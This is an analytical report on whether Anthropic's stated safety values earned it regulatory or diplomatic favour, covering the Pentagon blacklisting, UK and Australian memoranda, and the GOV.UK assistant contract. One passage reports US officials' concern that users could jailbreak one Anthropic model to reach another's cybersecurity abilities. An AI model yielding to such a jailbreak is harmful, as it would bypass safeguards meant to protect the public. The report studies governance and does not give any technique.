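# Can an AI developer's safety-first values justify regulatory or diplomatic favour?

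## What does it mean to favour a developer for its values?

In early March 2026 the US Department of Defense shut Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude AI models, out of military contracts because it would not drop its bans on military use of the models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The BBC reported that within days London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to praise the refusal and invite the company to expand in London.

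Both decisions were based, at least ostensibly, on the developer's stated values. These are whatever a developer says it stands for in its mission, policies and public statements, whether or not anyone can hold it to them. Favour means any advantage that a government gives one developer over others, so shutting one firm out also favours its rivals. The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the first announcement against Anthropic.

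Whether stated values justify favour depends a good deal on which statement, which advantage and what the argument between them is supposed to be.

### What a developer can point to

The broadest thing a developer can offer is a mission. In its 2021 incorporation papers, Anthropic promised to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions use the phrase "for the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, published both wordings from documents another researcher had obtained from the State of Delaware. The mission has some legal standing because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), this form lets directors consider a declared public purpose and the interests of people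 the company affects alongside shareholders' returns, and the directors decide how to weigh them. Nobody could tell from the clause alone whether a particular product launch had breached it, and the experts quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

A safety framework is much more specific. It is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, was still current on 2 December, when the policy page was last updated (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the thresholds are close to measurable. For example, one is met if Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research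 scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework", and the goals in the accompanying safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal early, in October 2026. It could have missed the goal, but it also set the goal, ran the comparison and marked it complete itself. The policy also aims at outside review of the company's risk reports, which would add an independent reader but give nobody the power to enforce changes.

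A company's safety framework gains legal force when a legislature adopts it. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 duties in separate compliance documents, so its voluntary commitments can come to differ from its legal ones. Officials can find what the company is legally required to do in the compliance documents.

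A usage policy, by contrast, sets contractual rules on what customers may do with a model, so it binds the customer, and the developer enforces it. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for example, barred the use of Claude to find new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. That is about as concrete as a stated value gets, but Anthropic changed the rule on its own and could presumably change it back.

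Limits that both sides write into a negotiated contract are harder to change. An opinion piece in The Next Web argues that a safety principle is enforceable in a contract but is only "a communication strategy" in a press release. That is right, but only the parties can enforce a contract, and the people a surveillance programme would monitor are not parties. Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that neither Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals, and concludes that contracts cannot substitute for a proper governance framework.

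Anthropic's governance structure includes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees vote a single special share that pays them nothing. Ortutay reports, from the company's filing to go public, that the trust elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote. The trust nominates the seventh, who needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. These rules specify exactly who votes but give very little guidance on what they should vote for. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board. A government that relied on the trust would in effect be relying on five people's willingness to sack directors.

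Finally, a government might favour a developer for its record of conduct. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, as reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The announcement came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that lists the company's "voluntary actions". Nobody can enforce a record, and a company can end a voluntary pause as freely as it began one. But outsiders can check at least part of an act, which gives it an advantage over a promise. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, though the public mostly has to take the company's word for why it is being held back.

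### Four kinds of favour

Diplomatic support and partnership are the loosest kind of favour, because ministers and mayors decide on them with little to restrain them except politics and their own budgets. They usually take the form of a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a signed statement of intent to cooperate that generally has no legal force. Britain's technology secretary signed one with Anthropic's Dario Amodei in February 2025. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) refers to AI "that aligns with our societal values", but it is "voluntary, not legally binding" and leaves future procurement decisions open. The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum in April that records a "shared understanding and intent".

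A memorandum like Anthropic's gives a developer access, publicity and some official goodwill, but it need not be exclusive. Five months later, Britain published a similar one with Anthropic's main rival, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). The advantage is over developers who have no memorandum. Khan's letter similarly offered Anthropic a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan tries to lure Anthropic to London after Trump fallout*, though a mayor does not write Britain's AI rules.

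Procurement involves public money, so the law constrains it. The purchasing department decides, and in Britain and the European Union its award criteria must concern what it is buying, not the bidder's general character, a requirement lawyers call the subject-matter link. The British technology department later selected Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic described the work as building on the 2025 memorandum, and as AI for government services "that puts safety first". The memorandum expressly left procurement open, so the order of events does not prove that the partnership led to the contract, though a competitor might wonder whether it did.

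A government can also use its purchasing power to exclude a developer. In the Anthropic case, the US government used a supply-chain-risk designation, which is a finding that a supplier's product could endanger national security systems. The designation shuts the supplier out of covered contracts. The defence secretary makes the finding, and the courts can review it.

Market access concerns whether a developer may sell its models, and on what conditions. Legislatures write those conditions and regulators apply them, normally in general terms, so officials have little room to approve a particular company because they like its principles. A developer can still gain an advantage if lawmakers base the rules on what some developers already do. Anthropic says its own framework "may serve some regulatory requirements", and a developer whose existing documents resemble the law has less to change.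 This is not quite favour, since rivals are free to write the same documents. A regulator comes closer to favour when it gives easier treatment to firms that sign up to something voluntary, such as the code of practice that developers can use to show they meet the EU's AI Act.

Regulators and prosecutors can favour a developer through lenient enforcement, because they choose whom to inspect, how long to allow for a repair and how large a penalty to seek. They are generally expected by law to treat like cases alike, but this is the hardest kind of favour to police because it leaves so little trace. A bidder knows when it has lost a contract, whereas a rival seldom learns that an inspector stayed away. Officials are probably also most tempted to rely on a reputation for good values here, since an agency with few inspectors has to choose its targets somehow, and leaving out developers that seem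 careful is an easy way to shorten the list.

### Three reasons why values might count

Suppose a government does want values to count. It could have any of three reasons in mind, and they need different kinds of proof.

One reason for a government to favour a developer for its values is to treat them as evidence of how the company will behave. The government cannot watch everything the developer does, or write a contract term for every capability that may appear next year. This reasoning holds only if the company's stated values predict its behaviour, above all when keeping to them costs money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing. The motto had no legal force, and critics have since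 accused the company of abandoning it.

Anthropic's framework shows how a sincere statement can still be a poor forecast. According to GovAI, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It reasons that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others carry on. That may well be correct, but an official who had relied on the 2023 version to predict the company's 2026 policy would have got an important part of it wrong.

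Values can also guide a choice between developers only if the developers' values differ. OpenAI, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, and The Next Web describes the two companies' red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons as nearly identical on paper. They diverged in 2026, when OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording and Anthropic did not. Even this difference may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI reportedly negotiated its own safeguards and the contract is not public.

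Another reason is fit, meaning that the developer's values show up in the product or its terms and the buyer wants a product like that. This reason holds whether or not values predict anything. A department that wants a cautious assistant for jobseekers can test whether the assistant is cautious. If it is, it meets the department's need, even if the company adopted caution purely to win the contract. To justify the choice, the buyer has to show that its need is legitimate and that the product has the properties to meet it.

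A developer's values can count for or against it depending on how well they fit a government's needs, which explains much of the contrast between Washington and London. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's values because it expected the company to act on them. A federal appeals court accepted this operational worry in September 2026. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the case, argued more broadly in an institute statement that a supplier cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

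Anthropic's defence makes two arguments, and only the first is about fit. It argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a claim about its product that engineers could in principle settle. It also argues that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, which is an objection to what the customer might do. The distinction between rejecting a product and punishing an opinion also matters legally. A month before the appeals court ruled, a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation as retaliation for the company's views. Anthropic has since petitioned over the appeals ruling, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026).

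Finally, a government might favour a careful developer to encourage others to be careful. This argument doesn't require developers to be sincere, since a selfish company that adopts real safeguards to win a contract has still adopted them. It also addresses a problem Anthropic raises, that if one developer stops to improve safety while others press on, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace". Favour could make up for part of what a developer loses by being cautious. The argument needs evidence that rivals changed what they do because of the favour, and that they copied the safeguards and not just the vocabulary. Mission statements are very easy to copy, so rewarding them will mostly produce more of them. The argument works better where the favour depends on a contract term or a release decision that someone can check.

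Punishing a developer can also influence its rivals. Rosen warns that the American designation may have a chilling effect across the industry, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That figure comes from a litigant, but even a small fraction of it would outweigh a friendly letter from a mayor. If other developers took any encouragement from the episode, it probably came from consumers rather than from London. The Next Web reports that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in the days after OpenAI's deal, while Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart.

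## What did Britain and Australia offer Anthropic, and why?

Britain had been courting Anthropic for a year before the company fell out with the Pentagon. On 13 February 2025, Amodei and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed a memorandum on "AI opportunities", which the UK government put online the next day. It refers to AI that fits "our societal values", but it is unclear whether "our" means Britain's values or those of both signatories. Either way, the phrase describes the AI they hope to see, and Kyle does not commend Anthropic anywhere in the memorandum for being more careful than its rivals.

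Most of the memorandum is about practical work. The two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. Anthropic would keep working with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, to understand what its systems could do and what security risks they carried. The memorandum also included less specific hopes for scientific research, start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI, and Britain would draw on Anthropic's Economic Index, a collection of data on how people use its models. Kyle did not promise Anthropic any money or a contract.

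### How Anthropic won the GOV.UK assistant

Less than six weeks later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology began looking for a company to build an AI assistant for GOV.UK. It published its *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) on 25 March and held a briefing for interested firms on 31 March. The notice was for developers with their own large language models, and very few companies in the world fit that description. Consultancies and integration firms could take part in the first stage only as partners of another bidder. None of the conditions mentioned safety policies or corporate values.

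The department planned the project in three phases, Scan, Pilot and Scale, ending with a national service. It had already done the scanning, through "two-way partnerships with AI vendors". Anthropic was probably one of these vendors, since its memorandum described this kind of exploratory work, and such a partnership would have let it learn earlier than outside firms what officials wanted. But Anthropic wasn't the only firm with existing links to the government. OpenAI (2025) says that the government had already used its technology to build a chatbot that gives small businesses advice from GOV.UK, and several tools for civil servants.

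The formal tender, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), followed on 18 August. It was an open competition with bids due on 12 September. The contract would run from October 2025 to October 2026, and the department could extend it by six months. Its estimated value was £0 because the winner would run a 12-month pilot without pay, according to *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), a notice from techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. The notice said the pilot would have a "clear pathway to production deployment" and that other specialists could expect paid contracts around it. techUK acknowledged that asking for free work would limit who took part.

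The department said it would choose a bidder on a "technical evaluation" and put the detailed criteria in the tender pack. As of March 2026, its public record of the procurement listed the market notice and the tender notice but no award notice. Outsiders therefore cannot see who else bid, how the bids scored or whether the criteria gave any weight to a bidder's approach to safety.

The government announced on 27 January 2026 that Anthropic would build the assistant, according to MLex's *Anthropic to create AI assistant to help UK jobseekers* (2026). Anthropic called it "one of the first major outcomes" of its work with the department since the memorandum. That description ties the project to the partnership, but Anthropic could also have won it on technical merit in a competition open to any qualified developer. Most likely, the partnership gave Anthropic useful knowledge and a reason to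 bid, and the £0 price then kept the field small. A large AI company can afford a year of free work if it leads to a national service, and Anthropic's head of UK business, Pip White, said the project was "setting the standard" for how governments use AI.

The best public evidence of how the British civil service chooses between models concerns a separate product, GOV.UK Chat. In October 2025 a peer asked what alternatives the government had considered before picking Claude. Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *Electronic Government*, answered that officials had tested OpenAI's models in earlier versions of GOV.UK Chat and were now evaluating Anthropic's. They based their decision on performance, security, data protection, cost and "alignment with government standards". A careful developer might do well on several of those criteria, but it would do so because of its product.

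In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind under their memoranda. In a written reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister named projects but no deliverables. Anthropic was building the GOV.UK assistant, OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice, and both had fixed dozens of weaknesses that AISI found in their models before release. Two days earlier another minister had said in *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026) that the assistant's pilot would end soon and that officials would then judge its accuracy and value.

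### London's offer after the Pentagon dispute

Sadiq Khan's letter of March 2026 is the clearest case in either country of a politician favouring Anthropic for its values. He accused the Trump administration of trying to "intimidate and punish" the company for keeping its ethical safeguards, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* reports that he also praised its "approach to safety and governance" and asked to hear what safeguards Amodei thought AI needed. That request offered Anthropic influence as well as a welcome, though a mayor has little power over AI rules.

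Khan's office told the BBC that it had held discussions that week with "senior leaders" of the company. The White House answered that it would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the American military fights. Khan also had economic reasons to write. In a recent speech he had warned that AI could become a "weapon of mass destruction of jobs" in a city that depends on finance and professional services. An expanding AI company would bring some jobs.

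The national government's approach came to light a month later, on 5 April, when the Financial Times reported that the technology department had drawn up proposals for Anthropic. These ranged from a bigger London office to a dual listing, with the company's shares trading in both London and the United States. In a summary for Reuters, Shah wrote that Britain was trying to capitalise on the company's fight with the US Defense Department. The prime minister's office supported the work, and officials meant to put the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May. The report relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the plans, and neither the department nor Anthropic immediately responded to Reuters. AI News notes that Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain and had hired former prime minister Rishi Sunak as a senior adviser the year before.

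On 16 April, eleven days after the report and more than a month before Amodei's planned visit, Anthropic confirmed that it had chosen a building near Euston station for about 800 people. CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic* (2026) puts the lease at 158,000 square feet, much more than 800 people need. The government's pitch deserves little credit for this. Companies rarely find a building of that size and negotiate a lease in a few weeks, and Anthropic had said in January that its London office was growing. IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) attributes the move to customer demand. OpenAI, which had no dispute with the Pentagon to escape, had announced its own first permanent London office shortly before, as CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026) points out.

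The idea of a London listing seems to have stalled. City AM reported that Anthropic had opened preliminary talks with Wall Street banks about going public as early as October, and the company does not appear to have announced a listing in London since.

Britain's April proposals would have done more for London's property and stock markets than for AI safety. The Pentagon dispute mattered because it might have weakened Anthropic's ties to the United States. A government with no interest in the company's red lines on surveillance and weapons could have seen the same opportunity.

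### What happened when Washington intervened

The relationship was tested in June 2026, when the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most powerful models. According to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026), American officials feared that users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards, and so reach the stronger cybersecurity abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the evidence concerned a narrow vulnerability, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone could halt the release of the most advanced models.

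The US government was now demanding more caution than Anthropic, a developer known for caution, thought reasonable. Anthropic may have been right about the vulnerability, but its stated values did not settle how much risk was acceptable. A foreign government that trusted those values would still have had to decide whether it agreed with Anthropic or with Washington about this model.

Britain favoured access, and the office of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for an exemption from the American restrictions. One source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and American officials indicated that if they relaxed the rules, they would probably do so for every country at once. Anthropic executives met Commerce Department officials in Washington on 15 June, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly joining part of the talks remotely, but the restrictions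 were still in place when the meeting ended.

Sixteen months of partnership had given Britain no claim on the models, and Anthropic could not have exempted it from an American order. The episode also changed British politicians' concerns. According to the UK Parliament's transcript of a hearing, a committee chair cited an early July Financial Times story that described advisers to the new prime minister as very worried about a "US-centric model" of AI.

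On 9 September Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. People in Britain feared that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed advanced AI. Under the 2025 memorandum, Anthropic was to continue its research collaboration with AISI, and in its January announcement the company had called that collaboration part of a "long-standing commitment" to safe and trustworthy AI.

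A later article, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), puts more of the responsibility on the White House. It reports that in September the White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had checked them. Anthropic did not share its Mythos model with AISI, but the published reports don't establish whether the request came before that decision. If it did, "declined" makes the company sound more wilful than it was, because a developer already in litigation with the US government had strong reasons to comply. If Anthropic had already decided, the lapse is more serious. Even on the kinder reading, the company's commitment to outside testing gave way when its home government objected, and Britain could not hold it to the memorandum.

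Access returned through talks between governments. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan also credited a recent summit where King Charles hosted ministers and technology executives. He was "very confident" that AISI would get the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

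In his speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed inspectors. There were only four at first, whereas AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. This is an argument for the state to find things out for itself, whatever the intentions of mill owners or AI developers. It also explains why Britain lobbied for access to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

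The official tone towards Anthropic stayed warm. On 30 November an MP asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to his American counterparts about the company's pause in releasing new models. In *USA*, the minister, Elmore (2026), replied on 3 December without saying whether they had discussed it. He did say that AISI had "strong relationships" with developers, "including Anthropic", and continued to test the most capable models before deployment.

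### What Australia signed

Australia signed its own memorandum on 1 April 2026, less than a month after the Pentagon shut Anthropic out, but the drafting began much earlier. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, met Anthropic in the United States in August 2025. An email released by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) shows that officials were discussing a memorandum with the company by mid-November. On 3 February 2026 a senior official sent other departments the final drafts of "MOUs with leading AI companies", according to correspondence from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026). The agreement was therefore nearly finished before Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon made news. The refusal can't have been the reason for the agreement, though it may have made signing more attractive or more awkward.

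The Australian Government's published text mentions values several times. The two sides hope that Australians will use AI "in accordance with our shared values". Anthropic commits to upholding "Australia's laws and values", with the stated purpose of keeping public support for its investment. A later clause on cooperation with the civil service includes "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". In the last two passages, Anthropic is promising to meet Australian standards, and Australia does not praise the values Anthropic already had.

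The Australian memorandum ends with a clause that the British one lacks. Under it, the agreement "does not confer any preferential treatment" when the federal government buys, awards grants or regulates, and the government remains free to deal with other companies in the same way. The British memorandum provides only that it does not prejudice future procurement, and does not address regulation. Read literally, the Australian clause rules out most of the official favour a developer might want. A rival that still suspected preferential treatment would have to rely on ordinary procurement and administrative law, because the memorandum is not meant to have legal effect.

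Access is itself a kind of favour, and the clause doesn't deny it to Anthropic. Amodei met the prime minister, and the head of the industry department was due to attend a dinner with him the same day. Officials also expected the memorandum to work like a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate detailed arrangements on AI safety or the use of AI in government. Each later deal would have to be judged on its merits, but a company with a signed agreement and a list of contacts would probably hear about opportunities sooner than one without.

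The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' ministerial briefing for the signing, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), is the best available record of what the government wanted. Its "What we want" section lists encouraging Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia first, recognising the memorandum second, and managing AI's effects on the economy and society third. The first message ministers were to deliver was that Australia is "a great place for Anthropic to invest", with renewable energy, land and talent. Safety appears further down, after investment, as one of the areas where the partners should turn intent into action.

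Officials reported the company's values as its own claims. They wrote that Anthropic "positions itself as a safety-focused AI developer", and Amodei's biography states that the company presents its work as focused on reliability and risk management. They did credit it with publicly documented approaches to risk and heavy spending on research. It was sensible for the briefing to distinguish what Anthropic does, or at least publishes, from how it describes itself. Nothing visible in the brief suggests that anyone in Canberra had checked whether the company's behaviour matched that description.

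The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Bilateral* (2026), a brief for an earlier meeting on 18 February in Delhi, lists similar priorities. Officials first wanted "major investments" that would benefit Australia and add to its energy supply. They then wanted to know whether Anthropic would pay for grid infrastructure, as it had promised to do in the United States, and what troubled it about Australian copyright law. Their fourth priority was a commitment to work together on the safety and security of advanced AI.

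In the last weeks of negotiation, at least some of the bargaining was about data centres. In the second week of March, Simon Writer, a senior official, wrote to Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, to ask how the memorandum could recognise the government's new expectations of data-centre developers. The final text commits Anthropic to following them. The talks also covered safety, and the released papers include the agenda of a technical meeting with Anthropic on how its Responsible Scaling Policy works in practice, how it tests for misuse, and how it would report a crisis that threatened public safety. Officials allotted only fifteen minutes to the company's safety, evaluation and monitoring methods, but this is direct evidence that they wanted to understand the safeguards as well as the investment plans.

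All of this comes from documents with large gaps. The department blacked out the entire list of "sensitivities" in the April brief, citing an exemption for material that could damage international relations. That passage may well deal with Anthropic's dispute with the US government. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources separately released the submission asking the minister to approve the memorandum, but most of the reasoning is missing. The only visible reasoning is that officials had been talking to "leading AI companies" in support of the National AI Plan, which the government published in December 2025.

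One of the gaps can be filled because the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released the same brief with different passages blacked out. Its version, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), includes a sentence missing from the other, which shows that Australia was high on Anthropic's list of places to build data centres. The company wanted to build outside the United States in "democratic countries that align with its values". Here the redaction had hidden an investment prospect, and it was Anthropic that cited values, as a reason for choosing Australia. One recovered sentence is weak evidence about the other redactions, but it fits the pattern of the visible text.

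The two sides emphasised different things when they announced the agreement. Anthropic (2026) called it a memorandum "for AI safety and research" and said that working with Australia's AI Safety Institute was central to it. The ministers, Ayres and Charlton, opened with the economy in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, welcoming AI investment "on terms that work for Australians" and then turning directly to the data-centre commitment. Nearly two months later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established".

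### Did Anthropic's values cause the favour?

Ministers mostly treated Anthropic and developers with different reputations alike, which suggests that they didn't choose Anthropic for its values. When Britain signed its memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, Kyle said that the AI revolution needed "companies like OpenAI" and looked forward to high-paid jobs and investment in infrastructure. OpenAI's announcement also refers to "democratic values". The agreement added a programme for sharing technical information to OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI. Britain also signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind. Cooperation on safety research was open to other developers too. The Australian brief from February mentions British plans to announce OpenAI and Microsoft as participants in the Alignment Project, a grant programme for keeping advanced AI safe.

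Australia's agreements are even more alike. On 23 April 2026, three weeks after signing with Anthropic, the same minister signed the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026). Apart from the company's name, the clause about "shared values" is identical to Anthropic's, as is the commitment to uphold Australia's laws and values, except for the spelling of "licence". The denial of preferential treatment also uses the same words. Officials reused this language for a second company within three weeks, so it cannot be a judgement about either company's character. South Australia's state government has signed its own memorandum with OpenAI (Godde, *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*).

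The two Australian texts differ in ways that reflect what each company is known for. Anthropic's covers safety immediately after the introduction, while Microsoft's first covers the company's investments, and only Anthropic's mentions making models reflect democratic values. Officials told ministers that they had tailored the subjects to "Anthropic's strengths" and that the agreement had a focus on advanced AI and safety. Anthropic's reputation evidently shaped what the partners planned to talk about. But on paper, Australia obtained more detailed safety cooperation from Microsoft, which does not make safety its main selling point. Microsoft's section on safety is longer and more specific than Anthropic's, and covers methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and research on people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

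Investment explains much of the Australian case, but not all of it. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, the release on the second agreement, the ministers Ayres and Charlton welcome a $25 billion investment by the company. In the week of the National AI Plan, Ayres, Chalmers and Charlton, in *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, had celebrated a deal involving OpenAI. When Anthropic signed its own agreement, it announced A$3 million for research partnerships. If Australia had ranked companies only by the money they had committed, it would hardly have signed with Anthropic first.

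Ministers were presumably thinking of future investment. Anthropic had told them that it might build data centres in Australia, and The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* shows how large the investment could be and what the company wanted in return. A change to copyright law would benefit every AI developer, so it would not favour Anthropic alone. It would still be a regulatory concession made to attract investment, and the company's commitment to safety would have no bearing on whether the change was fair to authors.

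Jobs and prestige explain most of Britain's April 2026 pitch, and access to models best explains the rest of the relationship. Twice in five months the government made diplomatic efforts to get access to American models, first for British users and then for its testers. It needed that access because the companies' systems were powerful, and would have needed it just as much if their owners had been reckless. Access does partly overlap with values, since a safety-minded developer ought to admit government testers before a launch. But both Anthropic and OpenAI did so, which makes it a poor reason for preferring either.

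Anthropic's values probably mattered as a minimum requirement. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic the first AI giant to join Australian National AI Plan* (2026) reports that Tim Ayres, the Australian industry minister, said the memorandum showed the country was "open for business" where investment fits Australian values. Ministers would have found it harder to appear at a signing with a company known for carelessness, and Anthropic's reputation for caution gave them an easy answer to critics. But the requirement was easy to meet, and several large developers met it.

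Only Khan's letter praised Anthropic for something it had done and OpenAI had not, and Khan had the least to offer of the officials involved. If either national government ever preferred Anthropic to an equally capable rival because it trusted the company more, the evidence would be in the scoring of the GOV.UK bids or in the redacted advice to Australian ministers on why Anthropic should come first.

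## Can a government hold a developer's usage limits against it?

Before the US government shut Anthropic out, it had trusted the company with far more sensitive work than Britain or Australia ever offered. Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), her 27 August ruling on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the dispute.

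The department used Claude under a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the department asked the model to do.

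### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The instruction covered all suppliers and looks like an ordinary purchasing condition, apart from a heading that read "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

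Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Dario Amodei defended them mostly on the basis of what the technology could and could not do. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic added that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

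One episode in the talks helps the department's case. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have intended this as flexibility, but to a military planner it would have meant phoning a company in San Francisco for permission during an emergency.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not say the models were unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.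 These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a security risk and the second treats it as essential to national security. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department wanted.

### The orders and the two designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Civilian agencies began cutting off access the same day. About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and promised a transition to "a better and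 more patriotic service".

The formal findings followed on 3 March, under two statutes. Congress enacted the first, Section 3252 of the military procurement code, after warnings in 2010 about attacks through globalised supply chains. It applies to national security systems and to sabotage by an "adversary". The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions made under it. Anthropic therefore had to file two lawsuits, which it did on 9 March, in California and in Washington.

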